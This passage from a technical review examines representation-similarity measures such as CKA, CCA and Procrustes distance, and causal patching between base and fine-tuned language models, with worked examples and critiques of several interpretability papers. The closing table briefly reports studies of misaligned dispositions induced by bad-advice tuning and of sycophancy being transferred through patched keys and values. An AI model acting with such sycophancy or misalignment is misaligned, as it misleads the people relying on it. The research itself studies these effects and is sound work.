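CKA does change when a shift affects only some inputs. If (5,0) is added only to the two points on the second axis, CKA drops to 0.10. If tuning shifts activations only on harmful prompts, CKA would therefore be lower on a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts but 1 on harmful prompts alone. The score also depends on whether each row is a single token or the average over a text. If tuning adds a fixed vector at the last token of every prompt, and all prompts are equally long, the averages all shift by the same amount and CKA on them stays at 1. CKA on individual tokens would fall.

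*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) computes CKA over tokens and takes a value of 1 to mean that fine-tuning left the layer's representation unchanged. The score alone doesn't show this, because CKA ignores a constant shift in the activations. The paper's largest CKA changes, in roughly the last tenth of the layers, are still evidence of change there. The paper also passes intermediate activations through the model's output head, which converts them into token scores, and a constant shift would normally change those scores.

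Zhao and colleagues measured the shift separately, as the distance between the average base vector and the average tuned vector. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and fell to about 0.94 at the end. The distance between the averages was below 1 for most of the network but exceeded 12 in the last five layers. The two sets of figures may not come from the same network, because the layer counts given with the distances fit a 40-layer model. Both measures show the most change in the late layers. If the figures are comparable, much of that change could come from the texts' vectors all moving together while largely keeping their arrangement.

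Neither the distance nor the CKA value is easy to interpret. Zhao and colleagues also report that activations become much larger in the last fifth of the layers in both the base and tuned models, so the distance may grow partly because the vectors are longer. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) notes that CKA values have no intuitive meaning. Some variants report an angle instead of a cosine, which makes the same change sound much bigger. A fall from 0.98 to 0.94 becomes a rise from 11 to 20 degrees.

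### What the alternatives leave out

*Mean cosine similarity* compares each text's base vector with its tuned vector and averages the results. It ignores the vectors' lengths but is sensitive to rotation, so it only makes sense if the two models use the same coordinates. Zhou's patching experiments suggested that they do, since allowing for a rotation made almost no difference. But when Chan and colleagues fitted the best rotation between Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and a version fine-tuned on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, it mixed many coordinates. After further reinforcement learning on that version, the best rotation matched coordinates nearly one to one. A low cosine similarity for a heavily fine-tuned model could therefore be partly due to a change of coordinates.

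The *distance between means* measures only the difference between the two models' average activations, which CKA removes by centring. It would be zero even if tuning had completely rearranged the texts' activations around the same average.

*Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) finds the weighted sum of base coordinates and the weighted sum of tuned coordinates that correlate most strongly across the inputs. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. The result is the same after any invertible linear transformation of the activations, including the stretch in the example. The argument for this invariance is that the next layer's weights could undo such a transformation, so no information is lost.

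Kornblith and colleagues object to CCA ignoring how activations are stretched, because training itself depends on the scale of different directions. They also show that CCA stops working once the vectors have at least as many coordinates as there are inputs. With 1,000 texts and 4,096 coordinates, for example, it would give practically any two models a perfect score. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) adds that some normalization steps apply this kind of stretching and do change a network's behaviour. CKA can be written as a version of CCA that weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it. This makes CKA sensitive to stretching, but also lets a few high-variance directions dominate the score.

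*Procrustes distance* is the distance left between two sets of points after rotating or reflecting one to fit the other as closely as possible. Its square is ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² minus twice the sum of the singular values of XᵀY. For the stretched points, the square is 4 + 20 − 16 = 8, so the distance is 2.83. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists the uncentred version among the measures that respond to constant shifts. However, many researchers centre the points first, which makes the distance insensitive to shifts, like CKA.

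The following table applies each measure to the four base points. The Procrustes distances are for points that have not been centred.

| Change to the four points | CKA | Mean cosine | Distance between means | Mean CCA correlation | Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate by 90 degrees | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Double every vector | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Stretch second axis by 3 | 0.78 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.83 |
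| Add (5,0) to all points | 1 | 0.10 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| Add (5,0) to the two points on the second axis | 0.10 | 0.60 | 2.5 | 0.64 | 7.07 |

Chan and colleagues add a measure of local structure, *neighbour overlap*. For each token, they find the *k* most similar tokens in each model, then divide the number that appear in both lists by the number that appear in either. In their reinforcement learning pair, CKA remained high, but the overlap was only 0.46 for five neighbours and 0.58 for fifty. An overlap of 0.46 means that a token kept roughly three of its five nearest neighbours. In the supervised pair, CKA dropped and the overlap for five neighbours was 0.05. The pairs also differ in starting model and training data, so the training method may not explain all of the contrast.

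They conclude that reinforcement learning preserved the overall arrangement of the tokens but reorganized it locally. That may be right, but they choose neighbours by cosine similarity without centring the activations, so a constant shift can also change which tokens count as neighbours. In the four-point example, (1,0) and (−1,0) point in opposite directions before the shift and in the same direction after it, so they become each other's nearest neighbours. Repeating the count on centred activations would show how much of the reorganization is due to a constant shift.

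A linear classifier of news topics, trained on the first model's activations and applied unchanged to the second model's, transferred better in the reinforcement learning pair than in the supervised pair. This test can detect a constant shift in the activations, but only along the directions the classifier uses.

### Behaviour and model stitching

A low CKA score doesn't prove that behaviour changed. If tuning stretched one axis by 3 and the next layer divided that coordinate by 3, the output would be the same, although CKA would be 0.78. CKA can fall much further in high dimensions. With 4,096 equally varied coordinates, stretching a single one without limit brings it down to 1/64, or about 0.016. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that pairs of networks can compute the same function while their CKA tends to zero. In a transformer, every later layer reads from the residual stream, so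 all of them would have to compensate for the stretch. Fine-tuning is unlikely to make them compensate exactly, but it could make them compensate partially.

*Model stitching* also takes the output into account. Researchers take the first layers of one network, train a small map that converts their activations into input for the remaining layers of a second network, and run the combined network. If it performs well, the first network's activations contain the information that the second network's remaining layers use, in a form that a simple map can translate. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* compared stitching with CKA on image classifiers, partly using artificial images designed to produce the same activations in the first network as ordinary test images. On the artificial images, the two measures could differ considerably.

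The trained map is a weakness when the aim is to find what tuning changed, because a linear map with an added constant could exactly undo any of the first four changes in the table. If tuning had produced a behaviour through a constant shift, the map could remove the shift, and stitching would make the two networks appear equivalent. Patching between a base and a tuned model avoids this because it inserts the activations unchanged.

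### From matching layers to fine-tuned encoders

CKA became popular largely because of one test. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten small image-recognition networks with the same design but different random starting weights. For each layer of one network, they found the most similar layer in another and counted how often the two were at the same depth. Linear CKA picked the layer at the same depth 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and between 1.4% and 15.1% for the variants of CCA.

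The advantage was much smaller in transformers trained to translate from English to German, where each of 75,804 tokens was a row. All the measures did reasonably well. Linear CKA's accuracy ranged from 74% to 96%, depending on where in the layer the activations came from, and one version of CCA scored between 88% and 95%. A measure does well on this test if it can match layers despite the differences between training runs. But researchers comparing a base model with its tuned version already know which layers correspond, and want to detect differences between them that may be small.

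Researchers soon applied CKA to fine-tuning. The early work, now mainly of historical interest, used encoders, which are transformers that read a whole text and typically classify it rather than continue it. In *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021) fine-tuned three encoders on twelve language tasks. The row for each example was the vector of a special classifier token. In RoBERTa and ALBERT, the early layers still resembled those of the untuned model, but the later layers were largely unlike any layer of the untuned model. Phang and colleagues cite studies from 2019 and 2020 that had also found the most change in the layers near the output.

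They then removed top layers and fed the remaining activations straight into the tuned classifier. A RoBERTa model tuned to judge restaurant and business reviews scored 95.5 without its top four layers, against 96.1 with them. Those layers differed greatly from the base model but contributed little to the task. They also closely resembled one another, which suggests the main change happened lower down and the top layers mostly passed it on. The third encoder, ELECTRA, generally lacked this cluster of similar late layers, and removing even one or two layers made its performance fall quickly.

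## How layer width, sample size, dominant dimensions and choice of text distort similarity scores

With 1,000 inputs and vectors of 4,096 numbers, two unrelated sets of random noise get a CKA score of about 0.80, when they should score 0.

### Why unrelated activations can look similar

Suppose that X and Y each have *n* rows of *p* independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and that nothing links the two. CKA divides ‖XᵀY‖² by the product of ‖XᵀX‖ and ‖YᵀY‖, so its approximate value follows in three steps:

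1. Each entry of XᵀY is a sum of *n* products of unrelated numbers. The sum averages 0, but its square averages *n*. There are *p*² entries, so ‖XᵀY‖² is about *np*².
2. Each diagonal entry of XᵀX is a sum of *n* squares, which is about *n*. The *p* diagonal entries therefore contribute *pn*² to ‖XᵀX‖². The other entries behave like those of XᵀY and contribute about *np*².
3. The same holds for YᵀY, so the denominator is about *pn*² + *np*².

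CKA ≈ np² / (pn² + np²) = p / (n + p)

| Width *p* | Inputs *n* | CKA of unrelated noise |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 0.80 |
| 1,024 | 1,000 | 0.51 |
| 4,096 | 10,000 | 0.29 |
| 4,096 | 100,000 | 0.04 |

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* quotes an approximation that gives almost the same result, *p*/(*n* + *p* + 1), for two representations of equal width.

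A base model and its tuned version are obviously related, but the bias affects them too. If the two sets of activations partly agree, the same calculation gives:

measured CKA ≈ true CKA + (1 − true CKA) · p / (n + p)

The distance from a perfect score is therefore multiplied by *n*/(*n* + *p*), which is about a fifth for 1,000 inputs and 4,096 coordinates. At those sizes, a true score of 0.69 would come out as 0.94. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves that, with a fixed number of inputs, the score tends to 1 as the width grows, however little the two representations share.

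Zhao and colleagues also used 1,000 texts, and their lowest scores were around 0.94. Converting these to 0.69 would be wrong, because real activations are much less evenly spread than noise.

### Effective dimension

The activations in the noise example vary equally in every direction, but in a real layer a few directions usually account for most of the variance, so *p* in the formula should be replaced by the *effective dimension*. This is commonly measured by the participation ratio, which is the square of the summed variances along the principal directions divided by the sum of the squared variances. It equals *p* if all directions vary equally and 1 if only one direction varies. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, note that the effective dimension of neural network activations is typically far below the number of coordinates.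 At an effective dimension of 50, unrelated activations on 1,000 texts would score only 0.05.

Differences in effective dimension can make one layer look more similar than another, even though the residual stream has the same nominal width at every layer. If two layers both had a true score of 0.70, but one had an effective dimension of 20 and the other 500, they would score about 0.71 and 0.80 on 1,000 texts. Someone reading the profile would wrongly conclude that tuning had changed the first layer more.

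More inputs make similarity estimates more reliable, but the row count can overstate how much data there is. If every token is a row, 1,000 texts of 200 tokens supply 200,000 rows, but these provide less information than 200,000 independent inputs would because tokens from the same text resemble each other. For image models, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) found that a diverse subset of 10,000 images was enough to estimate linear CKA accurately on a dataset the size of ImageNet, which has over a million images.

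### Debiasing and shuffled baselines

The bias comes from the diagonals of the two Gram matrices. A diagonal entry is the dot product of an input's activation vector with itself, which is positive whatever the model has learned. Both matrices therefore have large positive diagonals, and CKA counts this as agreement. In the noise example, the diagonals account for nearly all of the numerator.

The *debiased* estimator sets both diagonals to zero and adjusts the centring for the missing entries. For unrelated activations, the remaining products average out to zero, so the score stays near 0 at any width and can be slightly negative. Kornblith and colleagues added this estimator in an update to their paper, and Nguyen and colleagues used it to calculate scores in batches.

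In its first test, *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* compared a random matrix of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with other random matrices of 10 to 250,000 columns. By the paper's approximation, ordinary CKA should rise from 0.07 to 0.71 as the number of columns grows, but the debiased score stayed near zero.

The second test compared layers of two image-recognition networks with brain scans of people looking at the same pictures. Ordinary CKA was only slightly higher for correctly matched scans than for scans in shuffled order. With debiased CKA, the shuffled scans scored about zero and the matched ones had small positive scores in some brain regions. Only the debiased scores reproduced a known pattern in which early visual areas resemble early network layers and later areas resemble later layers. The bias in ordinary CKA was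 probably more severe here than in a comparison of language models, because the study had scans for only 720 images and its network layers differed in width.

Gröger and colleagues correct the bias by shuffling the rows of one matrix, usually 200 times, and recomputing the score each time. They then subtract the level that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed and rescale the result so that a perfect score is still 1. For linear CKA, the correction approximately reverses the inflation formula above, and they report a close match with the debiased estimator. The method also works for measures that have no debiased version.

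They applied it to a claim that language and vision models become more alike as they improve. On 1,024 image–text pairs, calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for the Procrustes distance from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for an index based on shared nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Two unrelated models share neighbours at a rate of only *k*/(*n* − 1), about 1% for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs, regardless of width.

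The same paper describes a bias that grows with depth. Researchers who don't know which layers correspond often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 2 layers each have four pairs, while two with 128 layers each have 16,384, so the highest chance score tends to be higher for the deeper models. Gröger and colleagues confirmed this on random data. Correcting each pair separately did not remove the effect, but it disappeared when they shuffled all layers in the same way and recorded the highest score from each shuffle.

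Comparing each base layer with the same layer of the tuned model avoids that search. But picking the layer with the lowest score still means selecting among noisy values, and a shuffled baseline does little to correct for this because it only tests whether the two models have anything in common. A base model and its tuned version clearly do, so the open question is whether one layer changed more than another.

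### One large dimension can decide the score

Suppose that one coordinate of a layer has variance 10,000 and the other 4,095 have variance 1. Tuning leaves the large coordinate alone and replaces all the others with unrelated values. With enough inputs to make the bias negligible, only the large coordinate contributes to the numerator:

CKA = 10,000² / (10,000² + 4,095) = 0.99996

Tuning has replaced 29% of the layer's variance and all but one of its coordinates, yet the score has dropped by 0.00004. CKA squares the variances, so a coordinate with 10,000 times the variance of another gets 100 million times the weight. Much smaller outliers are enough to raise the score considerably:

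| Variance of the unchanged coordinate | Its share of the total variance | CKA after replacing the other 4,095 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 0.0002 |
| 64 | 1.5% | 0.50 |
| 200 | 4.7% | 0.91 |
| 10,000 | 71% | 0.99996 |

Conversely, if tuning replaces only the coordinate with variance 10,000 and leaves the other 4,095 unchanged, CKA falls to 0.00004.

Debiasing doesn't solve this problem, because the large coordinate would still dominate with unlimited data. A brain-imaging study, *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025), used debiased CKA and still found that it favoured regions whose activity has a few dominant components. The practical effect was modest, since the scores correlated at 0.91 across brain regions with those of another common similarity measure. The large coordinate also lowers the layer's effective dimension to about 2,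 which leaves almost no finite-sample bias to correct, so the debiased and ordinary scores can agree even when neither reflects most of the layer.

In many language models, a few coordinates of the residual stream reach hundreds or thousands of times the typical size, mostly at the first token of a text and sometimes at punctuation. These extreme values tend to appear a few layers into the network, stay nearly constant through the middle and shrink again near the output.

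Dominant dimensions are spread unevenly over depth, which could produce a misleading layer profile. Suppose every token is a row, each text has 200 tokens, and one coordinate in a middle layer is 1,000 at the first token and 0 everywhere else. Its variance is about 5,000. If tuning replaced the other 4,095 coordinates, each with variance 1, CKA would still be 0.9998. In a late layer without the outlier, the same replacement would lower CKA to about 0. The profile would be flat through the middle layers and drop at the end, even though tuning had changed the middle and late layers equally.

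Zhao and colleagues' CKA profile has roughly this shape, and they found that activation sizes change in the last fifth of the network. Either outliers or a real change in the late layers could explain part of the late drop. Recomputing the scores without the largest coordinates would help distinguish between them.

### Which tokens go into the comparison

Leaving out the first token removes much of the problem when every token is a row. If researchers instead average over the tokens of each text, the outlier enters every average. A value of 1,000 at the first token adds 10 to the average of a 100-token text and 2.5 to that of a 400-token one. Averaging also reduces the ordinary variation in the other coordinates. The largest remaining difference between texts may then be their length, which pushes the score towards 1 because it is the same for both models.

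Using only the last token avoids the first token but makes the comparison sensitive to how each text ends. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, gave language models 2,048 random strings of 100 characters and found each string's nearest neighbours by last-token activation. In early and late layers, the neighbours were mostly strings that ended in the same few characters, so the agreement between models on these neighbours reflected spelling. Middle layers did not follow this pattern and were dissimilar between models.

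### Do the scores follow behaviour?

Davari and colleagues prove that when some of the points move together while the rest stay put, CKA between the original and altered sets approaches a limit, often close to 0, as the distance moved grows. In the earlier four-point example, adding (5,0) to two of the points lowered CKA to 0.10, and a longer shift in the same direction would bring it to 0.

They then tried this on an image classifier. They took the activations of the last layer before the output for 10,000 training images and moved one class further away from the others, without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA fell to nearly 0, though the same linear classifier could still sort both the original and the altered activations with over 90% accuracy. Moving a single image's activation far enough also drastically lowered the score.

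In another experiment, they retrained the network to keep its outputs while changing the CKA scores between its own layers:

| Aim of the retraining | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9% |
| Make all layers similar to one another | 85.5% |
| Make all layers dissimilar | 85.4% |

Researchers could make the table of layer-by-layer similarity scores look like a Christmas tree or a sword in networks with 85.3% to 85.7% accuracy. In the network with artificially similar layers, training had moved the activations for a group of images from one class away from the rest, which is broadly consistent with the theorem.

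These networks were trained to target the score itself, which ordinary fine-tuning does not do. Davari and colleagues say they don't want to cast doubt on CKA in general, and that some of the changes they studied may not occur in many applications. They recommend using several measures together. Still, post-training could plausibly shift activations only on harmful prompts, and CKA would depend on the size of that shift whether or not later layers used it.

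Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, ran a less artificial test of whether an index responds to changes that affect what a network can do and ignores those that don't. They deleted the smallest principal components from the last layer of BERT, an encoder model, and checked how well a linear classifier could still recognize a sentence's sentiment. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the typical difference between two BERT models trained from different random seeds.

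CKA did not reach that threshold until 97% of the components had been deleted, when the classifier's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). The Procrustes distance reached it with about 85% deleted, when accuracy was 70%, and a weighted version of CCA reached it with about 55% deleted, when accuracy was 75%. The deleted components were the ones with the least variance, so this is another case of the dominant-dimension problem.

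They also took large groups of models and measured whether greater dissimilarity from the most accurate one went with a greater gap in accuracy. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two orderings agreed perfectly:

| What differed between the representations | Accuracy measured on | CKA | Procrustes | Weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and pretraining seed | Sentiment | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
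| Deleted components and pretraining seed | Sentiment | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Unusual inference problems | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numerical reasoning | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

CKA did best when the representations came from different layers, which fits its original success at matching layers between networks. It came last in the third row, which is closer to comparing a base model with its tuned version because all 100 models started from the same pretrained BERT. Those models had similar accuracy on ordinary examples but ranged from 0% to nearly 60% on unusual ones, and all three measures detected some of this difference using only activations on ordinary examples. None of the measures was much use in the last two rows.

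### Web text and instructions

Even an index without these faults could compare the models only on the texts it was given. Wolfram and Schein compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. They used last-token activations, as with the random strings, but this time counted how many of each text's ten nearest neighbours the two versions shared.

On web pages, the two versions were very similar at corresponding layers throughout the network. On prompts from IFEval, a test of instruction following, they were much less similar in the later layers. A researcher who used only web text could have concluded that instruction tuning had barely changed the later layers.

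Wolfram and Schein suggest that late layers may handle functions that instruction tuning targets, while early layers parse the input in much the same way before and after tuning. They also consider that the developers may have trained only the later layers. Another explanation is that both models predict the next word of the page at the end of a web page excerpt, but at the end of an instruction the tuned model is about to answer while the base model may continue the text. Late activations are close to the output, so they would differ even if an earlier layer had determined whether the model would answer.

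The result comes from one pair of models and uses shared neighbours, so CKA might give a different profile. Like Chan and colleagues' neighbour overlap, the measure relies on cosine similarity, so a constant shift could affect it too. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* compared 64 vision models on 23 image datasets. Similarity scores varied little between datasets for pairs with very high average similarity, and varied most for pairs in the middle range. A base model and its tuned version will often be in the very similar group, so their scores may depend less on the choice of inputs. The Gemma comparison suggests that this may not hold for late layers when the prompts target exactly what tuning changed.

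Chat templates add another choice. A template is the fixed text and special markers that surround a user's message and show the model where its answer begins. Instruction-tuned models usually learn to expect one, while a base model may have seen its markers rarely or never. Researchers can therefore compare the models in three ways, each with its own difficulty:

- If both models get plain text, the tuned model works outside its usual format and may not behave as it does in use.
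- If both get the template, the inputs match, but the base model has to process unfamiliar markers, and some of the difference may come from that.
- If each model gets its own usual format, both work under normal conditions, but the inputs differ, so the score mixes the effect of the template with the effect of the changed weights.

The template also affects which tokens are worth comparing. If every prompt ends with the same marker, the last-token activations no longer show the spelling effect seen with the random strings. The template can also dilute averages over tokens. If a 20-token question is wrapped in 20 template tokens, half of the average comes from text that is the same in every prompt. In these models, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so template tokens before the question have the same activations in every prompt and can't show how the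 models treat different questions.

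## How causal patching between a base model and its tuned version works

A CKA score can fall because of a change that no later layer uses. Patching measures the effect on the output, so it can detect that such a change is unused.

### The procedure and its score

1. Choose a set of prompts and an output measure, for instance the logit of the first word of a refusal minus the logit of the first word of a compliant answer.
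2. Run both models on each prompt. The difference between their results is the *total effect*.
3. Decide which model supplies the replacement (the *source*) and which receives it (the *target*), and save the chosen part of the source's computation.
4. Run the target on the same prompt, overwrite that part with the saved version, and let the target compute everything that comes after it.
5. Divide the change in the target's result by the total effect:

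recovered fraction = (patched − target) / (source − target)

If the base model scores −2 and the tuned model +3, the total effect is 5. A patch that moves the base model to +1 recovers 3/5, or 0.6, of that effect. For patches from the base model into the tuned model, the same formula gives the share of the behaviour that the patch removes. The fraction is negative if the patched model's score moves away from the source model's, and above 1 if it overshoots.

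Sun and colleagues divide the change a patch causes on each prompt by the gap between the two models on that prompt, then average the fractions. Prompts on which the models hardly differ can therefore dominate the average. Suppose the gaps on two prompts are 5 and 0.1, and a patch moves each result by 0.5. The fractions are 0.1 and 5, and their average is 2.55. Dividing the summed changes by the summed gaps instead gives 0.20.

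A base model and its tuned version differ in everything that post-training changed, whereas the two prompts in single-model patching can differ in just one fact. The prompts and the output measure therefore have to isolate the behaviour being studied. If the measure also gives higher scores for tidy formatting, patching will identify layers that handle formatting.

### What researchers replace

| Replaced part | What the hybrid computes | What a large effect means |
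|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after layer *k*, all positions | The source's layers up to *k*, then the target's | The source's layers up to *k* are enough to produce the effect |
| Residual stream after layer *k*, one position | The source's state at one token, the target's computation elsewhere | The target's later layers can use what that state contains |
| One attention or MLP output | The source's update, added to the target's stream | The update carries the effect, though earlier layers may have caused it |
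| Keys and values of chosen tokens | The target's processing of new tokens, which draws on the source's version of earlier ones | The effect reaches the answer through those tokens |
| Weights of a layer or component | The source's weights, applied to the target's activations | The changed weights matter, given the target's other weights |

Patching an MLP's output and transplanting its weights can give very different results. If tuning left the MLP in layer 20 unchanged, transplanting its weights has no effect, but patching its output could still have a large effect because changes in earlier layers alter the MLP's input and therefore its output.

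Sun and colleagues found this kind of difference in Llama-3.2-3B when testing instructions to answer in all capitals. Attention heads in the middle layers scored highest under activation patching, while neurons in shallow layers scored better under weight transplants. Disabling a few of the top heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring only those heads in the base model recovered little of it. Restoring the top shallow neurons recovered much more.

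They also traced which neurons feed the 20 highest-scoring heads. Averaged over those heads and six tasks, about 35% of the traced neurons matched those found by weight transplants. This supports their view that the shallow neurons supply a signal which the heads pass on. For each head, they transplanted only the query and output weights, because several heads can share key and value weights. The head scores therefore don't reflect any effect of changes in the key and value weights.

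### Why the residual-stream curve is cumulative

Let *h*ₖ be the residual stream at all token positions after layer *k*. Layer *k* + 1 computes its result from *h*ₖ alone, including the keys and values for attention. Once the source's *h*ₖ has replaced the target's at every position, nothing that the target computed in its first *k* layers can affect the output:

output = target's output head ( target's layers *k* + 1 to *N* ( source's *h*ₖ ) )

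The source's embeddings and first *k* layers produce its *h*ₖ, so the hybrid is the source network through layer *k* and the target network after that. Transplanting the weights of those embeddings and layers into the target would give the same outputs.

When the patch is applied after the last layer, every layer in the hybrid comes from the source, and only the final normalization and output head come from the target. If tuning left those two unchanged, the patched output equals the source's output and the recovered fraction is 1. This holds for any pair of models, whichever layers tuning changed.

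The score at layer *k* is thus a running total. To estimate what a group of layers adds, researchers have to take the increase across that group, as in this invented example for a 16-layer model:

| Patch after layer | Recovered fraction | Increase since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 12 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Patching after layer 16 gives the highest score, but layers 13 to 16 add only 0.10, and layers 5 to 8 add the most. These increases apply only when the source supplies all the layers below and the target supplies all the layers above, because the effect of one layer can depend on the others.

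Patching only the last prompt token's state gives different results. If the answer is one token long, that state determines it, so a patch after the last layer again recovers everything. If the answer is longer, the patch can affect later tokens only through the keys and values that the remaining layers compute from the patched state. No layers remain after the last one, so a patch there changes only the first answer token. A patch after an early layer transfers few of the changes that tuning made. The effect on a long answer could therefore peak in the middle layers even if tuning had changed all layers equally.

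### The mid-layer peak in Llama-3.2-1B

Chaudhury (2025) compared the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B with its Instruct version in *Alignment is Localized*, using 80 pairs of responses in which human annotators had preferred one response and rejected the other. The output measure was a margin, the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. Chaudhury replaced the hidden states of one layer at a time. Patches from the tuned model raised the margin most in the middle layers and had little effect in the early and late layers. Chaudhury concludes that preference alignment is located in a mid-layer bottleneck.

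In Chaudhury's controls, patching the base model with its own activations or with random noise had almost no effect. Mixing in a growing share of the tuned activations raised the margin gradually, and patching from the base model into the tuned one changed little. Chaudhury acknowledges that the study covers one model family, a small part of one dataset and only single-layer interventions. The paper describes the Instruct model as the product of supervised fine-tuning but labels it "DPO" in a figure, so the comparison doesn't isolate preference tuning.

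The paper doesn't state which token positions the patch covered. If it replaced the residual stream at every position, patching after the last layer must have reproduced the tuned model's margin, apart from differences due to the final normalization and output head. A small effect in the late layers would then mean that the total effect of tuning on the margin was small, and that the mid-layer hybrid favoured the preferred responses much more strongly than the tuned model does. The weak effect in the reverse direction would fit this. If the patch covered only one or a few positions, the mid-layer peak could come from the choice of position. In either case, the peak doesn't show that tuning mainly changed the middle layers.

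Comparing the peak with the total effect would help, but Chaudhury reports raw log-probabilities. The mean effect of the patch at layer 9 was 160.3. A margin of 160 means odds of about 10⁶⁹ to 1, which is possible only because log-probabilities are summed over all the tokens in a response. Response length can therefore distort the result. If a patch lowered the log-probability of every token by 2, and the rejected response were 80 tokens longer, the margin would rise by 160 without any change in preference.

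Heimersheim and Nanda warn of a related problem with metrics that take the difference between two answers, where a patch that only damages the model can look like an improvement. The noise control is evidence against general damage here, but its result is puzzling because noise at every position should leave the model unable to predict either response. The average margin could then stay the same only if gains and losses cancelled out across the pairs.

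Chaudhury also used LASSO, a form of linear regression that sets weak coefficients to exactly zero. For each pair of responses, the regression predicts the patching effect from the distance between the two models' final-token activations at each of 16 layers. Only layer 8 had a nonzero coefficient, −0.18. The negative sign means that patching helped less on pairs where the models differed more at that layer. If the effects are in the same units as before, the coefficient is also tiny, since a one-standard-deviation increase in distance would predict a gain only 0.18 smaller, compared with a mean effect of around 160.

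LASSO may give only one layer a non-zero coefficient even when several layers are important. When predictors are strongly correlated, it tends to keep one and drop the others, and distances at neighbouring layers should be correlated because the residual stream carries differences forward. Suppose the distances at layers 7 and 8 have a correlation of 0.95 with each other, and of −0.28 and −0.30 with a standardized outcome. With a penalty of 0.12, LASSO gives layer 8 a coefficient of −0.18 and layer 7 exactly zero, although layer 7 predicts the outcome almost as well. In samples of 80 pairs, the gap between two such correlations typically varies by about 0.035, so LASSO could easily have selected layer 7 in a different sample.

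Another experiment reduced the tuned activations at layer 9 to their four main components. The effect was 161.6, almost the same as with the full patch. The paper's text says these components account for about 15% of the variance, but its table gives a variance ratio of 0.986, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The similar effect is unsurprising if 98.6% is right, because the reduced patch was then nearly identical to the full one. The result would be much stronger if the figure were 15%, since most of the activation would then be irrelevant to the effect. The higher figure is plausible because a few very large coordinates can dominate the activations.

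### One patch at layer 26

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, studied models trained to give the same answer whether or not the prompt suggests a wrong one. For the main patch, they used a training method that pushes the residual stream on the misleading prompt towards the residual stream on the plain prompt. They then patched from the trained model into the original Gemma-3-4B-Instruct, which is the base model in this comparison even though it was already instruction-tuned.

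Replacing the residual stream at layer 26 recovered 78% of the accuracy gain on multiple-choice questions. Recovery was highest in layers 22 to 32 and low in early layers. The patch covered the final prompt token, and the answer was a single letter, so a patch after the last of the model's 34 layers should recover the entire gain if training didn't change the output head. High scores in late layers are therefore expected. The layer 26 result is more informative because it shows that most of the change was already present at the final token with about seven layers remaining. Layer 26 itself may have contributed very little to that change.

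The 78% was measured only on questions that the trained model got right and for which the base model gave the suggested wrong answer. This selection set the base model's accuracy to zero, so a patch could not make it worse. The result is well above the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, but it doesn't show whether the patch would make the base model's correct answers wrong.

Patches from another variant, which trains on the model's own unbiased answers as text, recovered only a little. That variant had barely worked on this model. The extra share of answers that followed a misleading hint was 0.520 before training and 0.524 after, whereas the variant behind the layer-26 patch had reduced it to 0.001. Gautam and colleagues take the small recovery as one sign of a different mechanism, but it could also be small because the variant had no improvement for a patch to transfer.

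They also added the average shift from training to an attention or MLP output, then subtracted the resulting change from the residual stream at a later layer. This removed essentially the whole effect, which they take as evidence that the residual stream transmits it. But if they added the shift only at the final token, as their general set-up suggests, this result follows from the architecture, because the subtraction restores the base model's residual stream at that token and nothing else that affects the answer has changed.

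### Keys and values at a few template tokens

Loos and Eberle replaced keys and values in all layers at once, so their experiments locate behaviour by token and leave the question of layers open. They tried three amounts: all prompt tokens except the last, the whole prompt, and the prompt plus every generated token. Larger patches generally had larger effects. The results depended mostly on the kind of behaviour:

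| Behaviour | Tuned model's keys and values in the base model | Base model's keys and values in the tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Conventions: German, lowercase, blanket refusal, step-by-step reasoning | Mostly transferred; lowercase reached only about 48% on one Qwen model | Mostly removed the behaviour, except reasoning on Llama |
| Dispositions: misalignment from three kinds of bad advice, sycophancy | Transferred to a substantial degree once the patch included the last prompt token | Mostly removed it; sycophancy needed larger patches |
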